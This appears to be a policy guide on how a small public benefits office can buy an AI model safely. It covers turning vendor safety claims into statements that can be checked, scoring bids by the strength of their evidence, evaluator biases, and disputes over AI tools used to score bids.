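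Under the EU's 2014 directive, an authority can use competitive dialogue, in which it describes its needs, discusses possible solutions with selected bidders, and then invites final tenders. It may drop some solutions in stages during the discussions. In the "competitive procedure with negotiation", bidders submit initial tenders and then improve them, but the minimum requirements and award criteria are not negotiable. Authorities may use these procedures only in certain situations, such as when they need an innovative solution or have to adapt something already on the market. Buying an assistant that must follow local benefit rules would probably qualify.

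Dialogue with vendors helps a buyer that does not yet know what evidence to ask for. It can also let the most persuasive vendor define the problem, particularly if nobody on the buyer's side can challenge that vendor's engineers.

### Who should judge

The county's panel needs a contracting officer who knows the rules, someone who can read a test report, and a caseworker. The caseworker may be the only member who notices when a confident-sounding answer gives the deadline for the wrong benefit, but is easy to leave out because this looks like a technology purchase.

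There is good evidence that the buyer's competence affects how contracts turn out. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Decarolis and colleagues combined US federal contract records with staff surveys that measured each office's competence. They used employee deaths as a source of chance variation in competence, because good offices might get easier contracts. More competent offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. The researchers estimated that if every office had matched the top tenth, which included NASA, the whole sample would have had 4.8 million fewer days of delay and $6.7 billion less in overruns.

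These outcomes concern time and money, so they are not evidence that competent offices choose safer products. Cooperation within the office seemed to account for much of the effect. If that is also true of buying AI, a specialist will help more by going through B's test results with the caseworker than by writing a report that nobody else on the panel understands.

The specialist does not have to work for the county. A state technology department, a university or a larger neighbouring county could lend one for a few days. Decarolis recommended sharing experts for road bids, and the approach suits AI because vendors sell much the same assistant to many counties, so one careful review of a test report can serve them all. Each county would still need its own caseworkers to check answers about local rules.

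Counties can also buy jointly, which spreads the cost of evaluation and gives them more influence over a large vendor, but a bad choice then harms claimants in every member county. More often, a county joins a contract that another government or a purchasing cooperative has already awarded. The original competition may not have evaluated safety, and the winner may have added AI to the product since then. The county should read the original evaluation before relying on it.

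Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when few people have the expertise. A researcher may own shares in a bidder or receive funding from the company whose model the bidder rents. If bidders A and B rent the same model, that funding might not favour either of them, but it could make the researcher too ready to accept the provider's safety tests. British authorities must prepare a conflicts assessment before they publish a tender notice. The county could ask each evaluator for a written declaration that covers model providers as well as bidders. Someone with a minor tie might still explain a test method to the panel without scoring any bids.

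To save time, the *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion* recommends "on-the-spot consensus", in which evaluators read a proposal, discuss it, agree on its merits and write down their reasons straight away. If the panel has only one technical expert, the other evaluators may defer to that person. If everyone rated the proposal privately before the discussion, the ratings would at least show where non-experts, such as a caseworker, disagreed with the expert.

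A small office could reasonably use a language model to check whether each bid includes the required test report. Using one to score the prose is riskier, because bidders can ask a similar model to grade their drafts and keep rewriting until the score stops rising. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI in bid evaluation. Officials already use AI for related tasks, and the GSA memo on the new Part 15 directs staff to try the agency's chatbot before emailing the policy team.

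### How much effort to spend

How carefully a buyer should evaluate a system depends mainly on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone and whether staff would catch the error first. Price is a rougher guide. The county might sort its AI purchases as follows (the effort figures are invented).

| Purchase | Route | Evaluators | Working days before award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of internal meetings | Pass/fail requirements, then lowest price | One IT officer | 2 |
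| Draft letters that caseworkers check | Tradeoff with one demonstration | IT officer and caseworker | 10 |
| Answers sent straight to claimants | Tradeoff with phased evaluation | Panel of three and a borrowed specialist | 30 |

At $600 a day, 30 days of evaluation would cost $18,000, or less than 2% of the assistant's price for one year. If choosing the wrong bidder would cost the county and its claimants $450,000, the evaluation pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by four percentage points. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the calculation makes it hard to justify spending only two days on the assistant or as many as 30 on meeting transcripts.

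### A small process for the benefits office

The office could first check whether any current supplier is about to offer a similar assistant under an existing contract. The three panel members would sign their declarations and list the few harms they worry about most, with wrong appeal dates near the top. The borrowed specialist would then spend a day on the draft solicitation. The solicitation would set out a tradeoff in which the other factors count for significantly more than price, describe both phases, and identify which statements will become contractual promises.

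In the first phase, bidders would send short proposals with the pass/fail documents and any test results they already have. The panel would give advisory notices and eliminate only bids that fail a stated minimum. With three bidders, eliminating bidders early saves little work. The main reason for two phases is to let bidder C stay in the competition and produce test results in the second.

For that phase, A, B and C would bring the staff who will run the service. Their assistants would answer the same questions from claimants in the same week. Panel members would each rate the sessions on their own before discussing them. If state law permits negotiation, as it does in many states, the contracting officer would then negotiate with the remaining bidders about their promises, collect final offers and record the reasons for the award.

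The process depends heavily on the borrowed specialist, who may not be available for long. If the office gets only one day of the specialist's time, it should use that day before the solicitation goes out, while it can still easily change what bidders have to submit.

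## Turning safety claims into statements that can be checked

The county does not have to write its safety questions from scratch. The GovAI Coalition, to which more than 600 US public bodies belong, publishes a form for AI vendors called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Most of its 23 open questions are sensible. They cover the data and conditions under which the vendor tested the system, its performance metrics and current results on them, whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study. However, a buyer who sends out this form is likely to get fluent, relevant answers that contain very little it can check.

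### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

*Disclosure or Marketing?*, a paper by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and one at TechBetter, analyses 39 sheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. It also draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and then settled their differences. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information and 3 means specifics.

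Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting a 3 for intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 sheets got a 1, ten got a 2 and seven got a 3. Most answers about governance were poor, and some vendors gave a broken link or left the box for their responsible-AI strategy empty. On evaluation, 21 sheets contained no performance results, although the paper also reports that 22 got the lowest score. Eighteen of the 21 mentioned a metric but gave no figure. No vendor got a 3 for its performance metrics.

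None of the evaluations vendors reported used a public dataset, so a buyer could not rerun one or compare two products without the vendors' help. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and gave no further detail. Another answered the question about performance with time savings, including a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports. Those savings are useful for a busy office to know about, but they don't measure how often the product makes errors.

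Vague answers can also look better than informative ones. One vendor of an internal chatbot wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy" and got a 1. Another reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% and got a 2. An evaluator without a rubric might well prefer the first vendor, because "high accuracy" sounds better than 79.5%.

These vendors had chosen to work with the coalition, so they may be more open than most. But they were filling in a general form that competitors could often read, and the coalition's review mainly checks that the form is complete. A bidder for a $1 million contract might put in more effort. The researchers also had to decide which FactSheet questions matched each part of the rubric, and other choices could change the counts.

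### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told the researchers that they worry about public-records law. One said "Everything's FOIAed" and expected competitors to obtain the answers through a freedom-of-information request. The worry is reasonable, since an earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers might become public. Another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build on another company's model and cannot see its training data or licences.

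These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A vendor that rents a GPT model cannot describe the training data, but it can put 500 questions to its finished assistant and count the wrong answers. Publishing the count would not reveal its prompts or code. It might show that the product is worse than a competitor's, which is a good commercial reason not to publish, but a public buyer does not have to accept it.

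The researchers want buyers to keep using the FactSheet, which they think works best for starting a conversation, and to judge quality with audits, pilots or tests. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Another vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", which is useless as evidence but gives the buyer an obvious next question. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the co-authors, advises agencies to judge a completed sheet by whether it is informative enough to start that conversation.

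This advice suits market research better than a scored competition. In a competition, officials have less freedom to talk to bidders, and a vendor that has built trust over months of talks could have an unfair advantage. The county could use the FactSheet early to learn what vendors can measure, then send every bidder a stricter form with the solicitation.

### The Pieces Technologies case

A vendor can also give a precise number that a buyer cannot check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patient records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. According to Healthcare Dive, it also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

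In September 2024, the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement. The office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*, by the lawyers Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), adds that the state thought the claims might have broken its law on deceptive trade practices.

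Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces objected that the agreement concerns only how the company reports hallucination rates and does not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common way to classify hallucinations in these summaries by severity.

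The company paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the advertised rate was right. The company agreed to define any metric it advertises and disclose how it calculates the result. It must also give customers documentation on the data or models used in training, the product's intended uses, and its known limitations. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if the company asks.

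The advertised rate is hard to check partly because it does not specify what the company counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, at most about 54 of those would contain a severe error. If it is per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements (an invented number), the limit is about 1,080 errors. The definition of "severe" could change the total even more. Checking a claim about such rare errors also requires a very large test.

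### A template for a checkable claim

The Texas terms cover definitions, methods and limitations. A buyer comparing bids needs a few more details, including which version was tested and what result would disprove the claim.

| Part of the claim | What the bidder states |
|---|---|
| System version | The exact release, the underlying model, its settings and the filters switched on |
| Harm | The event that counts as a failure, and who decides doubtful cases |
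| Conditions of use | Who uses the system, in which languages and for which subjects |
| Measure | What the tester counted, and out of what total |
| Threshold | The worst result the bidder is prepared to promise |
| Data | Where the test cases came from, how many there were, and whether the buyer can see them |
| Tester and date | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and when |

The measure is the easiest part to get wrong. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns buyers that "accuracy" is only one of several metrics and that non-experts confuse it with precision. Suppose the county's assistant should hand a conversation to a caseworker whenever a claimant's deadline is close. In 1,000 test conversations, 50 claimants have a close deadline. The assistant hands over 40 conversations, including 30 of those 50. It makes the right choice 970 times, so the bidder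 can truthfully report 97% accuracy even though the assistant missed 20 of the 50 claimants who needed a caseworker.

But the assistant missed 20 of the 50 urgent claimants, so its recall, the share of urgent cases it caught, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its handovers that were urgent, is 75%. An assistant that never handed anyone over would still be 95% accurate. The county should therefore ask for recall if missed deadlines are the main harm, and for precision as well if caseworkers have little time to spare.

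The next table applies the template to three typical vendor sentences. All the figures are invented.

| Vendor's sentence | A version the county can check |
|---|---|
| "Our assistant gives highly accurate answers." | Release 3.2, with the attached model settings and filters, gave a wrong appeal date in 9 of 600 answers (1.5%) to claimants' written questions in English and Spanish. We promise no more than 2%. The questions came from another county's case files and are attached. Two of its caseworkers marked the answers in September 2026, at our expense. |
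| "Industry-leading safeguards protect personal data." | Release 3.2, with the same settings and filters, disclosed another claimant's details in 2 of 500 attempts (0.4%) by testers writing in English as members of the public. We promise no more than 1%. A security firm we hired wrote the attempts and ran them in August 2026. The county may inspect them. |
| "A human is always in the loop." | Release 3.2, with the same settings and filters, passed 288 of 300 conversations (96%) to a caseworker when an English-speaking claimant had an appeal deadline within seven days. We promise at least 95%. Our staff wrote the attached conversations and ran the test in October 2026. |

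The first rewrite covers only appeal dates, so the bidder would need a separate claim about eligibility. The third depends on the county as well as the vendor, because passing on an urgent case achieves little if no caseworker opens it for a week. All three also look worse than the originals, and a bidder who admits nine wrong dates will regret it if a competitor can get the same points by writing "highly accurate".

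### Writing the solicitation

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer can turn a principle such as transparency into a specific requirement and then into a clause. The clause can be a mandatory requirement, an evaluation criterion or a condition for accepting the finished system. In the paper's example, staff must be able to override every recommendation from a case-handling system, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. The proposal is conceptual and untested on real purchases, but it fits the way the county already has to write a solicitation.

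The county could make logging every answer a pass/fail requirement and score bids on their rate of wrong appeal dates. It could then use the rate the vendor promised as the pass mark in the acceptance test. For the scored part, the solicitation might read: "Evaluators will credit a safety claim only if the bidder has completed all seven parts of the form and attached the result. Statements about policies, values or experience earn no points under this factor." The county would decide separately how many points each kind of evidence earns.

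The county should fill in the harm, the conditions of use and the measure itself. If it leaves them to the bidders, A can choose a harm that its assistant rarely causes, and its results will not be comparable with B's. ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025) takes a small step in this direction. It adapts the coalition's form for requests for proposals and suggests using the purchase's stated scope to limit the description of the system's inputs. Bidders would supply the version, threshold, data, tester and date, and would put the threshold in the part of the offer that binds the winner.

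The form should allow "not tested" as an answer. That answer would earn no points, but bidder C could tell the truth without being eliminated. Each bidder should also list every test of the named harm it has run on the current product in the past year, including those with bad results. The county may not be able to verify the list, but a bidder that signs a false one has made a definite misstatement, which is easier to prove than an exaggeration.

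A strict form can discourage bids if it covers too many harms. Five harms require 35 entries, which a small firm can manage, but 40 would require 280, and probably only A would bid. The county may also have missed a harm that vendors know about from other customers. It could ask one unscored question about what else has gone wrong and include any new harms in its own tests.

### Questionnaires, standards and safety cases

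Closed questions are harder to evade than open ones. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics lists documents such as performance results and the method of validation. For each one, it has a box for whether the vendor provided it and another for whether it is adequate for the state's use. The second box matters because a vendor can supply a performance report that covers the wrong language. To fill it in, someone in the office still has to know what an adequate report looks like.

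The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form for AI developers, uses tick-boxes with follow-up questions. A developer that ticks independent red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system misbehave, must then say whether a national AI safety institute took part. Buyers can quickly compare tick-boxes across bidders, but a bidder can easily tick a box without having done the work. The county should credit a tick only if the bidder attaches the supporting report, and should check that the report covers the version on offer.

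In May 2025, the engineering association IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3119-2025, a 177-page standard that guides the buyer through the whole purchase. Gisele Waters, who chaired its working group, told NASPO (2025), an association of state purchasing officials, that it contains more than 26 tools. These include risk registers and rubrics for scoring vendors, according to IEEE's *Responsible Procurement of AI (RP-AI) Training*.

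The standard's six processes begin with defining the problem and end with monitoring the contract. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* explains that evaluating the vendor and evaluating its product are separate processes. Separating them would help the county avoid crediting A's assistant for A's impressive policies. However, the standard is a lot of reading for a small office making one purchase, and more tools do not guarantee a safer choice. A state or a purchasing cooperative could more easily adapt the standard once for many counties.

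A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Madalina Nicolai's 2024 project for an AI governance course proposes using them in public purchasing because they focus the developer on one question: "How do you know that your system is safe enough?" A developer cannot answer this with the seven-part template, because the template deals with each claim separately.

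Suppose claimants ask the county's assistant 10,000 questions about appeal dates a year and it gets 1.5%, or 150, wrong. The bidder argues that this is safe enough because the assistant always tells claimants to check the date on their letter. If 80% of the claimants given a wrong date check, 30 will rely on it, but if 20% check, 120 will. The bidder has tested the error rate but may have no evidence about how many claimants check their letters. A safety case requires the bidder to state what it assumes about this, and the county can then ask for evidence or find out for itself.

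Safety cases are also long, persuasive documents, which bidder A writes very well. The county could reduce that advantage by supplying the outline, limiting each step to a few sentences and scoring only the attached evidence. A safety case would be excessive for a tool that transcribes meetings, but two pages on appeal dates seem worth the effort when a tool's answers go straight to claimants.

### Protecting confidential evidence

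To judge how often an assistant gives a wrong date, the county needs the claim, the result and enough detail about the test to see whether the result is believable. It rarely needs source code, full prompts or the rules inside a filter, and not asking for them is the simplest way to protect a bidder's secrets.

The bid could have a public part and a confidential annex. The claim, the threshold and the overall result would be public, because the winner has to keep the promise and claimants have an interest in knowing what it is. The test cases and a list of failures could go in the annex, because some of them might help an attacker. If this material is too sensitive even for the annex, the specialist could sign a confidentiality agreement and read it on the vendor's own system.

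Companies already share security audits in a similar way. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, an auditor's report on the company's controls, limits its use to management, customers and other parties who know enough about the service to understand it. A vendor that shares such reports with its customers will find it hard to justify withholding a test for wrong appeal dates from a public buyer.

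Public-records laws commonly protect trade secrets, but the county cannot widen that protection by promising secrecy. Before bids are due, its lawyers should tell bidders which kinds of material the county expects it can withhold and how to mark it. The solicitation should also state that evidence a bidder refuses to show will get the same score as no evidence.

### Vendors that resell another company's model

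A bidder that rents its model may attach the model provider's safety report. The report can be honest and still have little to do with appeal dates. As TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* argues, a buyer needs assurance about the model as part of a particular system doing a particular public job. The county could ask each reseller the following questions:

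- Which model and version will answer claimants, and which company hosts it?
- Which results in the bid come from tests of the finished assistant, and which come from the model provider?
- Which filters belong to the provider and which to the vendor, and were they all on during the tests?
- How long can the vendor stay on the version it tested, and how much notice will the county get before a change?
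- Do the provider's terms allow the vendor and the county to test the system and share the results?

A supplier's answer can be useful even when it is unwelcome. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* includes a sample answer, for an IBM audio classifier, in which the supplier updates the model about once a year and customers who refuse the update cannot keep using the system. A buyer who reads that knows to plan for a new test every year.

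Some resellers will not know the answers. The form should let them write "unknown" and name the company that does know, which is more useful than a guess. Some vendors in the FactSheet study suggested a standard list of common models to choose from, because "everyone is using GPT". Bidders would not have to describe the same model in different words, and the county could send its questions to the provider once. If A and B rent the same version of the same model, the provider's report gives the county no reason to prefer either. Any difference in safety will come from the instructions, documents and filters that each added, and only tests of the finished assistants can measure it.

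## Scoring the evidence in a bid

After the deadline, the invented county's panel has a completed form from each bidder and must convert the claims into points. Ordinary criteria would again reward good writing. Open Contracting Partnership suggests criteria for AI bids such as "problem fit", bias handling, and risk and accountability. These are sensible subjects, but a bidder can score well on all of them by describing them. The panel has only one borrowed specialist, so it needs a rule that a caseworker can apply and that sets in advance how many points a description earns compared with a test result.

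### Five evidence levels

The county could rank the evidence behind each claim and cap the points for each rank. In the following scheme, the county scores four harms at 10 points each. The caps are invented, and a buyer can set different ones if it publishes them in the solicitation.

| Evidence level | What supports the claim | Most the claim can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | A statement, policy or promise | 0 |
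| 2. Vendor's own documents | A test report or design document without the test cases | 3 |
| 3. Vendor test with data supplied | Results, test cases and the assistant's answers | 7.5 |
| 4. Independent test | A result from a tester outside the vendor's control | 9 |
| 5. Buyer's own test | A result the county obtained with its own questions | 10 |

The score rises most when the vendor hands over its data, because the county can then check the result. If a bidder reports 9 wrong appeal dates in 600 answers, a caseworker can re-mark 50 of those answers in an afternoon. One error would fit the reported rate, but five would mean the bidder had marked its own test very generously. An independent test raises the score only a little more, partly because the vendor often chooses and pays the tester.

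Strong proof is not much use if the result is bad or the test has little to do with benefits. The panel therefore also scores each claim for result and relevance. For the result, a wrong-date rate of up to 2% might get 10, up to 5% might get 5, and anything worse 0. For relevance, a test gets 10 if it used the version on offer, for the same task and the same kind of user. It gets 5 if one of these differs in a way that could matter, and 0 if the vendor tested something else, such as the underlying model without the vendor's instructions and documents.

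The claim then earns the lowest of its three scores, for result, evidence and relevance. Suppose a university tested bidder C's privacy safeguards in an assistant C had built for a public library, and found that they worked well. The result gets 10, the evidence 9 and the relevance 5, because a library holds much less sensitive information, so C earns 5 points. An average would have given C 8 points, mostly for good evidence about a use the county did not ask about.

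| Harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong appeal date | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrong answer about eligibility | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Another claimant's details disclosed | 3 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Urgent case not passed to a caseworker | 3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Safety total (out of 40) | 12 | 30 | 20 |

Bidder A reports good results for all four harms but supplies no test cases. Bidder B supplies test cases for all four. Bidder C supplies them for the two kinds of wrong answer and admits that it has not tested how its assistant handles urgent cases.

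The scheme gives a firm with poor results a reason to withhold its data. A bidder that supplies its data and has a very poor result earns nothing, while A earns 3 points for a report that nobody can check. The county could lower the cap for unsupported reports to zero, but then a bidder that did honest work and has a good reason to keep its test cases private would also earn nothing for its report. The county's own test will remove most of the incentive to withhold data, provided the solicitation states that the test result replaces the vendor's. The scores above are based only on the written bids.

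### Minimums and points

Scored factors let a bidder make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Bidder C could lose 10 points on urgent cases and recover some of them with a low price. This trade-off is reasonable for differences the county would pay to reduce, but not for a failure it would not accept at any price.

A pass/fail requirement suits those failures, as well as legal duties that a bidder either meets or does not. It works badly when improvement beyond the minimum is valuable, because bidders earn no credit for it. For appeal dates, the county can combine pass/fail with points by rejecting any assistant that gets more than 5% wrong and awarding points for lower error rates. It should apply the 5% limit to a result it can check. Otherwise it will reject a bidder that truthfully reports 6% and keep one that claims 4% without having measured it.

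Simple document checks also help buyers handle a large number of bids. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said that requests to industry used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now bring in 500 (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies saw 40% more proposals and found nearly 90% non-compliant. A clerk needs only minutes to remove a bid that lacks a test report, and the panel never has to read it.

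The same framework offers a sample clause that requires vendors to disclose which AI tools they used to write a proposal, and warns that a bid without the disclosure may be ineligible. This would not help the county much, because B might use a chatbot to write its proposal and still have good test results, and a firm that lies about its tools is hard to catch. The framework also suggests phoning a vendor to ask about its written answers, which seems more useful. According to Wilkinson, Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently asked vendors how to tell proven ability from generated text. Under the evidence levels, a sentence without a test earns nothing, so the county does not need to know who wrote each sentence.

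### How far the weights matter

The county gives safety 40 points, function 30 and price 30. The table compares the evidence scores with the scores the panel would have given if it had judged safety on the narrative.

| Bidder | Safety: narrative | Safety: evidence | Function | Price | Total: narrative | Total: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 85 | 61 |
| B | 26 | 30 | 25 | 26 | 77 | 81 |
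| C | 24 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 76 | 72 |

A drops from first place to last. Nothing about the assistants, the prices or the weights has changed.

A losing bidder might object that the 40 points for safety decided the result. The buyer can test this by varying the points for safety from 10 to 60 and dividing the rest equally between function and price.

| Points for safety | Narrative totals (A / B / C) | Winner | Evidence totals (A / B / C) | Winner |
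|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5 / 83 / 84 | C | 76.5 / 84 / 83 | B |
| 20 | 83.3 / 81 / 81.3 | A | 71.3 / 83 / 79.3 | B |
| 40 | 85 / 77 / 76 | A | 61 / 81 / 72 | B |
| 60 | 86.7 / 73 / 70.7 | A | 50.7 / 79 / 64.7 | B |

If the panel scores safety from the narrative, A wins whenever safety is worth more than about 14 points. B wins if the panel scores the evidence and safety is worth more than about 6 points, or about 17 if the county keeps function at 30 and moves points from safety to price. Across the weights a safety-minded buyer would consider, the winner depends on how the panel judges safety and not on the exact weight. Giving safety more weight makes the narrative method worse, because A's lead grows from 2 points to almost 14 as safety goes from 20 points to 60. Much the same happened in the earlier model of polish against quality.

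Weights also imply how much extra the county would pay for safety, and officials should calculate that amount before publishing the weights. Suppose C bids $910,000 a year, B $1,050,000 and A $1,137,500. If the county scores price by dividing the lowest bid by each vendor's bid and multiplying by 30, the vendors get the 30, 26 and 24 points shown in the table. B leads C by 9 points overall, so B could raise its price to about $1.6 million before C caught up. If the county would not pay that much to get B instead of C, it has given safety too many points or price too few.

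Another weakness of price formulas like this is that each bid's score depends on the other bids. If a fourth firm offered a useless assistant for $455,000, C's price advantage over B would shrink from 4 points to 2. The county should therefore remove bids that fail the minimums before calculating price points.

The buyer should also keep the scoring scheme simple. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding on price and quality*, ran experimental auctions in which sellers competed on price alone, on quality alone, or on a score that combined them. The combined auctions were less efficient than theory predicts and gave the buyer less value. Bidders who have to work out the best mix of price and quality can get it wrong, so scoring auctions may lose some of their theoretical advantage in practice.

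### Numbers, adjectives and confidence ratings

Points make this kind of testing possible and let losing bidders follow the arithmetic, though they look more exact than they are. The county can defend choosing a bid with 81 points over one with 72, but a one-point lead might come from a single doubtful judgement about relevance.

Many US federal agencies use adjectives instead. *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) is a decision on an Army contract for support work at White Sands Missile Range, issued by the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests against federal awards. The Army had described its weights in words, stating for example that mission capability was "significantly more important" than past performance. Trax and its rival, Southwest Range, both got "Outstanding" for mission capability, and Trax was $29.4 million cheaper. The deciding official chose Southwest Range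 because evaluators had credited it with five "significant strengths" and Trax with one.

Officials decided that competition on the written findings behind the adjectives, not on the adjectives themselves. The advantage of this approach is that officials have to explain what is better about a bid instead of pointing to a total. But a label such as "Outstanding" can apply to bids that differ widely, and evaluators who look for strengths in prose will find more in a well-written bid.

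A confidence rating records how sure the evaluators are that a firm will perform. The Army rated both firms' past performance "Substantial Confidence", even though more of Trax's earlier marks were "exceptional". Such a rating has some appeal for AI safety because it lets a panel record low confidence in an impressive claim, but good proposal writers know how to inspire confidence. A county using confidence ratings could allow "high" only where it has the test data.

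For a small panel, it is probably best to score with points and write a sentence explaining each score. The points keep evaluators within the published caps, and the explanations help the deciding official choose between bids with close totals.

### What sways evaluators

Even experienced evaluators are influenced by more than the evidence in a bid. In three controlled experiments, procurement officials who could see the prices while judging quality gave the cheaper bid an unfair advantage. Revealing the prices only after they had finished scoring removed the bias. Schurr (2016) described five experiments on the same effect, using eye tracking and comparing professionals with novices. It concluded that evaluators tend to favour the cheapest bid over the best one.

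The contracting officer can easily remedy this by holding the price files until the panel has signed its quality scores. In the county's case, seeing the prices early would probably lead evaluators to favor C, which is the cheapest. C would need 9 more safety points to catch B. Bias is unlikely to add that many when evaluators work from fixed caps, but it could do so much more easily when they are grading essays.

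A good impression in one area can also raise scores in others, which psychologists call a halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be separate judgements. Something similar could easily happen if the panel scores the safety of A's assistant an hour after finding it fast and pleasant to use. The county can reduce the risk by scoring one harm at a time across all three bids, changing the order of the bids each time, instead of reading each bid from start to finish.

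The federal guide recommends that evaluators reach consensus on the spot, but evidence from research grants gives some reason for caution. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four mock panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers score the same applications. Discussion made scores more similar within each panel but increased the differences between panels. Agreement within a panel may therefore reflect who spoke first or loudest as much as the merits of an application.

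If the county's evaluators first score the claims privately, they need to discuss only the ones they scored differently. Most disagreements would be about facts, such as whether the attached test covered the version being offered, and the specialist can usually settle those.

### Whether strict evidence rules favour large vendors

Large vendors can afford more testing than small ones. Industry groups objected to the AI contract clause that the General Services Administration proposed this year, and one warned that the requirements could fall hardest on smaller and newer firms without the resources to adapt their products for government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*. That warning was about contract duties rather than bid scoring, but a county would create the same problem by demanding four independent audits from C.

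The scheme's caps limit this. A small firm can earn 7.5 of the 10 points with its own test if it supplies the data. If two people each spend three minutes marking every one of 600 answers, at $50 an hour, the marking costs $3,000. Marking for all four harms would cost about $12,000, which is not trivial for a new firm but is little more than 1% of a year's revenue from the contract. In the example, the rules even help C, which ranks last on the narrative but second on the evidence.

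A vendor that pays for independent tests of all four harms can still gain 6 points over one that tests carefully itself. If A did this and met every target, its total would rise to 85 and it would beat B. If the tests were sound, that would be a good outcome, because the county would finally have reliable evidence about A's assistant. But B might lose to a slightly worse product because it could not afford an outside tester. For smaller purchases, a buyer could give both kinds of test the same maximum score. The county's own test helps new firms most, because every finalist can earn the full 10 points without paying anyone. C's lack of earlier contracts is a separate issue from its test results.

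### AI tools that score bids

Officials with hundreds of bids to read have an obvious reason to use AI. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists tasks such as finding compliance gaps, summarising technical approaches and flagging inconsistencies. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a solicitation in which US Special Operations Command warned bidders that AI might also highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". The command reserved the final judgement for government staff.

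Trax's dispute with the Army has brought the use of AI in scoring bids before a court. After GAO denied its protest in May 2026, Trax asked the Court of Federal Claims to order a new evaluation for the roughly $450 million contract. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports Trax's claim that an AI tool hallucinated several times and made its bid look weaker. Trax cites a weakness that the Army had already admitted it assigned by mistake, calling it a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked.

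The Army told GAO that the mistake was harmless. GAO agreed, because the deciding official's reasons for preferring Southwest Range never relied on that weakness. The Army has also said that the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate proposals, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. Trax replies that the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board used AI, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings.

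The allegation is unproven, and the mistake alone is weak evidence for it. By Trax's account, its proposal used the disputed word, "mirroring", but in a different section, so a tired human could have made the same error. Trax's complaint about the record is more serious. If a tool also produced the strengths that won Southwest Range the contract, correcting one weakness does not establish who judged the bids. An earlier contractor, Salient CRGT, also alleged that AI had replaced human evaluators, but GAO treated that argument as abandoned. *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) says that no protest has yet produced a ruling on the merits.

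In October, industry and legal experts urged the council that writes federal acquisition rules to set standards for AI, Federal News Network reported. Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, argues that civilian agencies already have a rule and ignore it. He considers bid evaluation an obvious high-impact use under the White House memos. He counted more than 50 published AI uses in procurement and administration, and agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. His reading is plausible for a tool that ranks or rejects bids, but less so for one that summarises them. A specific rule would at least settle which tools count as high-impact, and it could require agencies to disclose their tools in the solicitation.

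A language model used to score bids may also favor padded or AI-written answers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested three models on answers padded with reworded repeats of their own points. Two of the models preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, papers and films picked the AI-written ones more often than people did. Both studies used models that are now old, so a current tool may behave better, and neither study involved tenders.

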